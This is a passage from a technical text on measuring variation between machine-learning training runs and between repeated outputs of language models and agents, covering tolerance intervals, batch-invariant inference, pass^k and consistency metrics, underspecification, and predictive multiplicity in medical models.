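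One remedy is the interquartile mean. A researcher pools the scores from all tasks and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A stratified bootstrap then gives a confidence interval. For each task, the computer draws a new set of runs at random from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the interquartile mean. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Pooling helps when there are few runs per task. As Agarwal and Castro (2021) explain in *RLiable*, three runs on each of 26 games provide 78 scores.

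The interquartile mean is useful for ranking algorithms but poorly suited to finding dangerous failures, because it discards the worst quarter of the results. Method B's interquartile mean is 88, the same as that of a method that never fails. The bootstrap does not help either when there is a single task and few runs. If all five runs scored 88, every resampled set also consists of 88s, so the interval has zero width.

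Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the performance profile, which does show the failed runs. It plots the share of runs that score above each threshold. For method B, it would fall from 100% to 90% at a score of 8, stay there until 88, and then fall to zero. Anyone who knows the lowest acceptable score can read the failure rate from the chart.

### How many runs are enough

No statistic can reveal a failure that did not occur in the sample. If a share p of training runs fails, the chance that n independent runs include no failure is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, n must be large enough to bring this down to 5%, so

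n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Share of runs that fail | Chance that five runs show no failure | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

Five runs, a common number in RL research, are more likely than not to miss a failure that affects one model in ten. Engineers should therefore decide the lowest failure rate they need to detect, then calculate the number of runs from it. They should also define failure beforehand, for example as any score below 60, because they may be tempted to explain away a bad run afterward.

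A few dozen training runs can reveal a failure but give only a rough estimate of how often it happens. One failure in 29 runs is an observed rate of 3.4%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.1% to 18%. With 10 failures in 100 runs, the interval is about 5% to 18%. These rates apply to the training method, and separate tests are needed to bound the rate of rare failures in one finished system.

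A tolerance interval is a range of scores, calculated from the available runs, that contains a stated share of those from all runs the method could produce, with a stated confidence. Tanaka and Mahmood describe it as an interpercentile range that is wider when there are few runs and approaches the ordinary one as the number of runs grows.

The simplest version takes the lowest and highest of n results. If ties are rare, the confidence that this range contains at least a share β of all possible runs is

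1 − nβ^(n−1) + (n − 1)β^n.

Five runs give only 8% confidence that at least 90% of future runs will score between the lowest and highest scores observed. Ten runs give 26%, and reaching 95% takes 46 runs. Where only low scores are dangerous, a one-sided bound is enough and needs fewer runs. With 29 runs, there is 95% confidence that at least 90% of future runs will score no worse than the lowest score observed. The 29 in the table comes from the same calculation.

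Tanaka and Mahmood prefer the plain interpercentile range because tolerance intervals are harder to interpret. Their choice is reasonable for comparing algorithms with 100 runs each, but even then the 5th percentile depends on only about five runs, and its 95% confidence interval stretches from the 2nd-lowest to the 11th-lowest score. When deciding whether to release a system, where overlooking a bad tail is the more serious mistake, the one-sided tolerance bound seems worth the extra explanation.

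### More data can make the spread wider

A measurement made with one amount of training data may not hold for another, even a larger one. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, trained small networks 50 times at each of nine training sizes, on six datasets. The table gives results on robot-arm movement data for one type of network, which predicted a value and estimated the uncertainty of that prediction. The error measure also penalises misplaced confidence, and lower scores are better.

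| Training examples | Mean error | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The spread between runs was about seven times as wide with 500 examples as with 50, but it had nearly vanished at 1,000. With 500 examples, a single run had only a 14% chance of landing within 10% of the average. The spread still peaked at 500 when the researchers used 20 or 30 repetitions instead of 50, so the peak was probably not due to sampling chance.

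The likely cause is that training divides the correction to each prediction by the square of the network's predicted uncertainty. If that uncertainty grows tenfold, the corrections become a hundred times weaker, and the network may never recover. Changing the training objective to soften this effect restored a steady decline in the spread, but choosing the best of ten restarts did not.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each run drew a new training set, so the spread reflects both the data and the seed. Four classification data sets showed no such peaks. Zhan and colleagues report a typical single-run error of 93.6% at the peak for a bicycle-rental data set, but the mean and standard deviation they list there (0.95 and 0.48) imply about 50%. But the robot-arm figures are consistent with each other, and they show that a team can't assume more data will make its training steadier.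 The team should measure the spread again after any large change in the amount of data, and concentrate its repeat runs on the training sizes where the first few results vary most.

### When one run costs too much to repeat

Agarwal and Castro estimate that five runs on 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 29 runs would take more than 5,800 days. For the largest language models, even a second run may be impractical.

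A team with a limited budget can save effort by doing the runs one at a time. If it wants 29 runs without a failure, it can stop and repair the method as soon as one fails. A method that fails 30% of the time will take 3.3 runs on average to produce its first failure. The team can also repeat only a part of training that takes less compute, such as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning one pre-trained model 30 times measures the spread that fine-tuning adds, but not any variation from pre-training.

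Another option is to repeat the whole training process at a smaller scale, but failures may depend on model size. Van der Wal and colleagues, for example, saw error spikes only in their largest models. Small runs can therefore expose a problem early but cannot rule one out at full size.

Engineers can also learn more from each run than a single score. For yes-or-no classifiers, Banerjee and colleagues measure how strongly a network's output favours one answer on every test case, then compare the distribution of these values for one model with the average distribution for a group of models. Their measure is roughly the share of cases an engineer must set aside before a statistical test can no longer distinguish the two distributions. It can reveal differences between models with the same accuracy, and they use it to suggest how many runs to include in an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs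 are combined into one decision. However, the measure doesn't compare results case by case, so two models could have the same distribution and still disagree about particular people.

With about five runs, it is best to publish every result, because percentiles calculated from so few runs are little more than the lowest and highest scores. A single run gives no information about the spread, and the team should say so plainly. Its case for release then has to depend entirely on tests of that one model.

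### What to report

Suppose a team trains a controller for a warehouse robot 40 times and scores each finished model from 0 to 100, with anything below 60 counting as a failure. Three models score 12, 31 and 44. The other 37 score between 79 and 91, with an average of 86. A conventional summary would be a mean of 81.7 with a standard error of 2.5, which sounds like a solid product. A useful report would contain the following:

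| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Varied between runs | Starting weights, data order, exploration, simulated world |
| Held fixed | Code, settings, length of training, test tasks |
| Score | Average of 50 attempts by the finished model |
| Runs started and reported | 40 and 40 |
| Median | 86 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 31 to 90, an IPR-90 of 59% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | (12 + 31 + 44 + 79) / 4 = 41.5 |
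| Failures | 3 of 40, or 7.5% (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 20%) |

Counting every run started guards against quietly dropping bad ones. The team must also decide when in training to score each run. Agarwal and colleagues found that some researchers reported the best score reached during training, or the best of several runs, instead of the final score. On the Atari games, this difference in reporting was larger than the real difference between the algorithms, and it made one algorithm look better than a rival that was probably superior.

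A learning curve usually plots the mean of all runs at each moment, but when 30% of runs fail, that line falls between the successes and the failures and matches no actual run. Tanaka and Mahmood instead draw every run faintly and highlight the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. In the robot example, a reader would immediately see that the 5th-percentile model scored 31 and should not be used in a warehouse.

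## Why one trained system gives different results on the same task

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but the same request can still produce different results. In a language model, some of this variation is deliberate, because the software that runs the model picks words partly at random. Some is an unintended effect of how servers do arithmetic. Agents' results can also vary because the files, websites and databases they work with may change between attempts.

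### How chance enters the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and begins the next step.

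Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the token "approve" has a probability of 60% and "refuse" has 40%. At 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at 0.1 they become 98% and 2%. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the token with the highest score.

A different token may change only the wording of a chat reply, but Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that it matters more in an agent, because the agent's text also contains its commands. Given the same complaint, a customer-support agent might ask a question in one run, look up the account in another and pass the case to a person in a third. Each action returns different information, so the runs diverge further.

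Engineers can repeat the random draws by saving the seed, but only if the probabilities are also the same the second time.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but identical requests can still get different answers. For its 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of them only 78 times. All the answers shared their first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

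Rounding is again part of the cause, because it makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In training, that order can depend on which units of the graphics processor finish first. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this does not happen when a trained model produces a token, because those calculations normally contain no step in which the finishing order matters. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one processor, gave the same result every time.

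The software does change how it divides each sum, depending on how many requests the server is handling together in a batch. A large batch keeps every processing unit busy with whole sums. When the batch is small, the software splits each sum among several units because some would otherwise sit idle. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which no individual user can see or control.

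The earlier example of a machine that keeps three significant digits also shows how this can change a word. It computes the scores of two candidates by adding four numbers for each:

| Candidate | Numbers to add | Large batch: one unit adds them in order | Small batch: two units add a pair each |
|---|---|---|---|
| "approve" | 100, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 100 | 100 + 0.8, rounded to 101 |
| "refuse" | 101, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | 101 | 101 − 0.8, rounded to 100 |

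The system's output is a refusal when the server is busy and an approval when it is quiet. Repeating the task under the same load would give the same answer, so an engineer who tests the server only on a quiet evening would see no variation.

When two candidate words have close probabilities, a model can choose different ones in different runs, even at temperature zero. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, compared two answers that a model gave to the same question at this setting. Where the answers first differed, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in the other "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The chosen word becomes part of the text from which the model computes every later word, so the answers rarely converge again.

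### How much the arithmetic matters

Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They also compared three number formats. BF16, the usual format for running language models, keeps two to three decimal digits, FP16 keeps slightly more, and FP32 keeps about seven.

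The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, for one model that writes out long reasoning before answering and one that does not.

| Model | Mathematics test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
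| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The 9-point deviation on AIME 2024 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30, each worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, gains and losses mostly cancel, and the same model's accuracy varies by about one point. The 12 set-ups also differ in hardware, whereas repeated requests to one server may differ only in the batch they are processed in.

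Reasoning models are more likely to vary between runs because their answers are longer. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a 200-token answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one change, and a 10,000-token answer is almost certain to contain one. On AIME, the length of the reasoning model's answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16.

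Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities instead of comparing finished text. They ran open models with up to 12 billion weights on four types of processor, one processor at a time, and repeated each measurement 50 times while other requests in the batch changed. Among the ten most likely candidates for each token, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, but roughly 1% varied by as much as five points.

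The variation was concentrated in tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and it was negligible near 0 and 1. The raw scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the pattern comes from softmax. With two candidates, a small change δ in the gap between their scores moves the probability p by about

p(1 − p)δ.

If δ is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, but one of 99% moves by only 0.1 percentage points. The pattern was much the same for every model and processor, and the variation grew with batch size.

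At temperature zero, a shift in probability changes the output only if it reverses the order of the top two tokens. A five-point shift would leave a token with 80% well ahead of one with 20%, so small shifts matter only when the top two are nearly tied. Fu and colleagues expect these shifts to affect the text at higher temperatures whenever several tokens are plausible. That seems right, but the random draw between two plausible tokens has a far larger effect than a change of a few points in their probabilities.

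They also suggest that engineers could estimate a system's sensitivity from the token probabilities in a single run. This would take much less computation than repeating every request, but they did not test how well the estimate predicts changes in the final answer.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Higher precision makes near-ties less likely to flip, but FP32 weights take twice the memory of 16-bit ones. Yuan and colleagues compromise by storing the weights in 16 bits and computing in 32. Even full FP32 left a little variation on the larger test (see table).

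Batch-invariant computation divides each sum in the same way regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in which a language model adds up long lists of numbers. Attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, was the hardest to rewrite. For a list of 1,000 entries, ordinary software might create four parts of 250 to occupy four processing units. The new version always uses parts of 256, with a last part of 232, so the order of the additions never depends on how busy the server is.

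With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model on one processor produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds with the ordinary software. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the ordinary software. The company had not put much effort into speed. Others have since built on its work. For example, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models.

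The method guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software. It also has to run on the server, so a customer who rents a model over the internet usually can't add it. The provider may also change the model without notice.

Repeatable arithmetic can help in training too. In reinforcement learning for language models, one program often generates the answers while another updates the weights. Small numerical differences between the two mean that the model learns from answers generated with slightly different probabilities from its own. In a comparison by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through a run that ignored this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs matched exactly, and also when a standard statistical correction was used instead.

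### A repeatable answer can be wrong every time

Suppose a model assigns 51% probability to the wrong dose of a drug and 49% to the right one. If the software samples from these probabilities, a nurse who asks twice has about a 50% chance of seeing two different doses and realising that something is wrong. With temperature zero and batch-invariant arithmetic, she gets the wrong dose every time, so asking again doesn't reveal the error.

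In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue broadly against determinism. They say that a language model produces a distribution of possible answers, and that a single fixed answer hides both the model's uncertainty and its rare failures. For example, a tester who sees one safe reply to a dangerous request learns nothing about the one reply in 100 that would be unsafe. The researchers prefer *distributional reproducibility*, in which the frequency of each outcome stays the same, and *semantic stability*, in which the wording may vary but the meaning does not.

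The case against judging a system by one answer per question is strong, but the case against repeatable arithmetic is weaker, because engineers can use it and still sample different answers. They can test a system with 300 different seeds to see how its answers vary, then save the seed for every answer it gives in use. If a patient comes to harm, an investigator can reproduce the exact answer, which also helps in finding the fault and checking the repair. The main drawback is that repeatable arithmetic is slower.

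In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals was true, using an identical prompt each time. In the 2025 round, which used GPT-5 mini, 80% of the answers were right.

| Result over ten identical prompts | Share of hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Right every time | 72.9% |
| Wrong every time | 13.9% |
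| Mixed | 13.2% |

Cicek and colleagues stress that more than a quarter of the hypotheses received at least one wrong answer. But for just over half of that group, all ten answers were wrong, which is a failure of accuracy, not consistency. For the hypotheses that received both right and wrong answers, the average success rate works out to about 54%, close to chance. According to Cicek, several claims received five answers of each kind (HealthDay, 2026).

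The study also shows that consistent answers can be poor evidence of skill. The model was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had failed to support, because it tended to call everything true. Its overall accuracy was 80%, so at least about 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported. A program that always answered "true" would have scored at least that much with perfect consistency.

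Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key may contain errors, because a published study can be wrong about its hypothesis. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the key, however. They advise managers to ask important questions several times, which exposes questions on which the model's answers vary. If the model is equally likely to answer a question either way, five answers will include a disagreement 94% of the time. Repetition can't expose an error that the model makes every time, which only a check against an independent source will reveal.

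### Measuring repeated success

*Pass^k* is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If a task's success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the task contributes p^k. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. It suits a programmer who can try ten solutions and keep one that works, but it is the wrong measure for an agent that issues refunds, because every attempt takes effect.

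Since nobody knows p, testers estimate pass^k from n attempts, of which c succeed. For each task they calculate

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With eight successes in ten attempts, pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.47. Simply cubing the observed rate of 0.8 would give 0.51, which is too high on average.

Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure, *outcome consistency*, which is the average over all T tasks of

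(2p − 1)².

The measure equals 1 for a task the agent always or never solves, and 0 for a task it solves half the time. The table compares two agents on 100 tasks. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the steady agent always solves 90 tasks and never solves the other 10.

| Measure | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | almost 1 | 0.90 |
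| pass^8 | 0.9⁸ = 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 | 1 |

The erratic agent even looks better by pass@8. Outcome consistency clearly separates the two agents, but it doesn't measure quality, since an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1. Testers should always report it alongside the average success rate.

With few attempts, outcome consistency also comes out too high. Imagine an agent that succeeds or fails by the toss of a coin, so its true consistency is 0. In five attempts it can't succeed exactly half the time. It gets all five right or all five wrong with probability 2/32, which scores 1. A four-to-one split has probability 10/32 and scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split has probability 20/32 and scores 0.04. The expected score is therefore

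(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2.

With K attempts per task, the expected score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K. With a single attempt, every agent scores a perfect 1. Testers can remove this bias by replacing the measured score S with (KS − 1)/(K − 1), which corrects 0.2 to 0. With five attempts, the erratic agent in the table has an expected score of 0.712, which the correction returns to 0.64.

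### Why agents succeed once and then fail

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* applies pass^k to agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The tasks come from OSWorld, a collection of everyday jobs in desktop programs and web browsers. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. On roughly four tasks in ten, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

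The agent's failures were concentrated in particular tasks. In a test with three attempts per task, its average success rate was 0.576. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, its rate of succeeding on all three attempts (pass^3) would have been 0.576³, or 0.19, but it was 0.454. The agent therefore succeeded either nearly always or nearly never on most tasks, so it is worth finding out which ones fall in between.

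Removing the randomness from the model did not settle the matter. The computer-use study ran three smaller agents at temperature zero with batch-invariant arithmetic:

| Agent | Average success, ordinary | Average success, deterministic | pass^3, ordinary | pass^3, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.329 | 0.293 | 0.222 | 0.166 |
| OpenCUA | 0.226 | 0.259 | 0.125 | 0.180 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 0.253 | 0.290 | 0.152 | 0.205 |

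Two agents improved and one got worse. If every attempt had been identical, pass^3 would have equalled the average success rate, but it stayed well below that rate for all three agents. The remaining variation presumably came from the computers the agents were operating. For example, a window might have opened a moment later, so the agent saw a different screen.

Cosmetic changes to the screen reduced pass^3 from 0.612 to 0.557 for an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but hardly affected an agent built on Kimi 2.5.

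Unclear instructions were a larger problem. An agent may interpret a vague request in different reasonable ways on different runs, when only one counts as success. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state the required result, and pass^3 rose from 0.454 to 0.576 for the GPT-5 agent and from 0.612 to 0.673 for the Claude agent. They used the program that grades the tasks to help write the clearer versions, so ordinary users, who have no such program, might gain less. Still, rewriting the instructions takes little effort and requires no change to the model.

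Engineers need to know where the variation comes from before they choose a fix. The table below adapts a longer list by Hydari and Iqbal to an agent that handles refunds.

| Where variation enters | Example | How to repeat the same conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens | The agent writes a different plan | Save the seed, settings and exact input |
| Server arithmetic | A near-tie flips between "approve" and "refuse" | Use batch-invariant computation on the same hardware and software |
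| Assembly of the input | A search finds a different page of the refund policy | Store everything the model received |
| Control software | A slow reply triggers a second attempt | Fix the software version and record the timing |
| Tools and outside world | Someone has updated the order since the last attempt | Replay recorded tool results |

A seed controls only the first row. A team that fixes the seed and still sees different refunds has to work through the others.

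### Whether better models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues' five-attempt test offers some evidence on whether this problem disappears as models improve, because it covered 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The test used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change their bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26.

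Over those 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the agent's ability to predict its own success, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve it on both benchmarks. (An early preprint of the study contained a mistake in the consistency calculation, so these findings come from the final version, published at the ICML conference in 2026.)

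The agents tended to use the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA, which makes costs and delays hard to predict. Many models often coped with a failed tool or a time-out but did worse when the same instruction was reworded.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs can differ in more ways. Some small models may also score as consistent mainly because they fail almost every time. Under the formula, a model that succeeds 5% of the time on every task has a consistency of 0.81, while one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.16. Comparing the models' pass^k would help distinguish the two explanations.

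The study has other limits. It tested only one agent design per benchmark, and 26 tasks is a small sample. Running agents at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they would be in products that use sampling. Reasoning models do not offer that setting, so their results include ordinary sampling variation and can't isolate the effect of server arithmetic.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the difference between a steady agent and an erratic one matters because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. If agents were perfectly accurate, they would also be perfectly consistent, and accuracy might be all that matters. Even near-perfect accuracy may not be enough, since an agent that completes a payroll task 99% of the time has only an 8% chance of getting through 250 working days without a failure.

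### Running the test

A team can measure the execution variation of its own system in five steps:

1. Record the model version, settings and instructions, and start every attempt from the same saved files and database.
2. Choose k from the way people will use the system. If an agent repeats a task eight times between inspections, pass^8 estimates the chance that the inspector will find no failure.
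3. Make at least k attempts at each task, and spread them over busy and quiet hours, because the load on the server can change the results.
4. Record the number of successes for each task as well as the averages.
5. Repeat the tasks with mixed results while holding one source of variation fixed at a time.

Suppose a shop runs its refund agent ten times on each of 50 past cases. The agent handles 40 cases correctly every time, six cases correctly in eight of the ten runs, and the other four incorrectly every time. Its average success is 89.6%, its pass^8 is 80.3%, and its outcome consistency is 0.92, or 0.91 after the correction.

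The list of cases is more useful than any of these figures. The four constant failures may share a feature, such as a foreign currency, that would let the shop send similar cases straight to its staff. The six mixed cases are harder because the agent usually gives the customer the right refund but sometimes doesn't. If the agent handles them correctly when the shop replays recorded database results, the shop should look for the cause in the database, not the model.

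The system may still fail on the 40 cases where it succeeded in all ten attempts. At the usual 95% confidence, that record is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% on any one case.

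## Judging whether the variation endangers people

To judge whether a measured spread is dangerous, engineers have to work out what a bad run would do to people and whether anyone would notice in time.

### From a spread to a hazard

Suppose a group of eight hospitals wants a model that picks out emergency patients who need an urgent brain scan. The hospitals see 20,000 patients a year with head injuries or similar complaints, and 1,000 of them need the scan. The engineers have trained the model 40 times. A typical version misses 5% of the patients who need a scan, and the worst version misses 14%. The engineers can turn these figures into a judgement by answering five questions:

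1. What does the worst plausible run do? The worst version would miss 140 patients a year, 90 more than a typical one. The method may produce even worse versions, because 40 runs give 95% confidence only that about 93% of future runs will do no worse.
2. Can the harm be reversed? A needless scan costs time and money, but a missed bleed can cause permanent brain damage. The engineers should therefore judge the system by the patients it misses and count needless scans separately.
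3. How many people depend on the same model? If all eight hospitals install one version, a bad one affects all 20,000 patients. If each hospital trains its own, a bad version affects about 2,500.
4. Does a person check the output? If doctors catch two-thirds of the misses in time, 30 of the 90 extra patients still get a late scan. The two-thirds has to come from a trial in which doctors see the model's output, because people may check less carefully once a machine has given an answer.
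5. Is the variation visible before use? An ordinary test can show that a version misses 14%, but not if the extra misses occur only among patients of a kind that the test leaves out.

The answers lead to different decisions:

| Harm from the worst plausible run | If tests reveal it before use | If tests do not reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor or easily reversed | Discard the bad runs | Release and monitor |
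| Serious, but a person reliably catches it in time | Set a release threshold | Release to a few sites and keep measuring how much the person catches |
| Serious and irreversible, with no reliable check | Set a strict release threshold | Do not release until training is steadier or the tests are better |

The scan model belongs in the bottom row because 30 more patients a year could suffer lasting damage despite the doctors' checks. When very many people depend on one model, it is prudent to treat the use as one row more serious. The boundaries between the rows are a matter of judgement, so the hospitals should set them before seeing any results.

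### Failures that ordinary tests miss

The hardest of these questions is often whether tests will reveal a bad run. A system is underspecified when training and ordinary testing leave open which of many models results. Underspecification became a common explanation for hidden failures after D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found it in several kinds of system (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

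One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. With β = 0.3 and D = 10 the growth rate is 0.2, and with β = 0.7 and D = 2 it is also 0.2, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the largest share of the population infected at one time is

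1 − (1 + ln R) / R, where R = βD.

This is 30% for the pair with D = 10 and 4.5% for the pair with D = 2. The value of D from which training happens to start determines the forecast.

With underspecification, some of the models would work well, but the ordinary test cannot identify them. The more familiar problem of misleading training data tends to affect every model. For example, if doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin spots they suspect, every model trained on those photographs is likely to rely on the ink and therefore fail on unmarked skin.

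D'Amour and colleagues tested for run-to-run variation in a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned the model ten times, changing only the random seed, and tested each version on 3,712 ordinary test photographs. They also ran a stress test, which covers conditions missing from ordinary test data, on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from training. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a diseased eye above a healthy one. The scores varied more between the ten models on the unfamiliar camera than on the ordinary test (one-sided p = 0.007).

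The small number of photographs weakens this result. Chance alone makes scores on 287 photographs vary about 3.6 times as much as scores on 3,712, and the comparison may not remove this effect entirely. Comparing two of the models more closely gives better evidence. Their predicted risks matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well on each of the four familiar camera types, but the two models differed markedly on the unfamiliar camera. A clinic that refers everyone above a fixed risk could therefore refer different patients depending on the seed.

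A second medical case shows how this could affect treatment. Researchers used the records of 703,782 patients to train 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with five seeds for each of three network types. The versions had similar scores on the ordinary test, from 34.6 to 36.6 out of 100. The scores fell and spread apart when the researchers altered the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Kidney function does vary somewhat during the day, but these changes should have had little effect on a model that relied on the patient's body rather than hospital routine. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed different numbers of decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times.

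Later work has confirmed the main point. Jordan's image networks, for example, differed far more on sketches than on ordinary photographs. But an apparent spread within a small group of patients can be noise, as D'Amour and colleagues found when they tested ten versions of a skin-condition classifier. The versions' accuracy varied noticeably on two of the skin types. Chance could easily explain the variation on one, which had 437 images (p = 0.29), but was a less likely explanation on the other, which had 798 (p = 0.03).

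Retraining with new seeds can also miss variation that comes from the data. George, Needell and Ustun (2025) point out in *Observational Multiplicity* that many training labels are partly a matter of luck. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying a loan is recorded only as having repaid or not. If a few borrowers' luck had been different, the same method would have produced another model and given other applicants different scores. This variation stays hidden because the lender collected the data only once.

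George and colleagues use simulation to estimate how much each person's prediction depends on chance in the training labels. They train a model, use its predicted probabilities to draw a new set of labels, retrain on those labels, and repeat, then measure how much each person's prediction varies across the repetitions. Predictions tend to vary most for people with unusual features or a probability near 50%. The estimate relies on the first model's probabilities being roughly right, so it is a warning sign rather than a precise measurement.

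### Whose prediction depends on the model

Predictive multiplicity is the existence of about equally accurate models that give different predictions for the same person. It needs its own measures because overall accuracy gives no information about individuals. Suppose the hospital group tests three versions of its scan model, A, B and C, on the same 1,000 patients, and each is right about exactly 900 of them:

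| Patients | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | Right | Right | Right |
| 50 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 30 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 20 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 20 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 50 | Right | Right | Wrong |

The share of people whose prediction depends on the model chosen, often called *ambiguity*, is (30 + 20 + 20 + 50) / 1,000, or 12%. The largest disagreement between two acceptable models is 10%, because A and C give different answers for 30 + 20 + 50 = 100 patients. Researchers often measure the largest disagreement with one chosen baseline model instead, and call it *discrepancy*. A and B disagree about only 40 patients, so a hospital that compared just those two would underestimate both ambiguity and the largest disagreement. Adding another model can raise either measure but never lower it, so neither means much without the number of models and the standard for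 calling them acceptable.

Ambiguity counts the patients whose result depends on the choice of model, not the patients whose result is wrong. Each of the three models makes 100 mistakes, so choosing between them only changes which patients some of those mistakes affect. Comparing the models identifies the 120 patients whose result was partly luck, but not the 50 whom all three get wrong. Those 50 may be in the greatest danger because nothing about their cases looks doubtful.

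In the largest medical study of the kind described here, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 models on five collections of medical images. For each combination of collection and network type, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. All but two of the 1,000 models in the main experiments were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group.

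Ambiguity ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood-cell images to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. The alarming 50% figure comes from only 156 test images and from models trained on just 546. The small test set also makes "equally valid" a loose term, since for that network the method could not distinguish a model with 11 errors in 156 from one with 25. A stricter test, which compares two models image by image, found many more differences. On abdominal scans, for instance, only 12% of the copies of one network were indistinguishable from the best copy.

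These doubts affect what the variation should be called more than how dangerous it is. A hospital that trains one model and checks it on 156 images cannot tell whether it got a good one or a bad one. The patient's result depends on which model the training run happened to produce, whether the possible models are equally good or the test is too small to show their differences.

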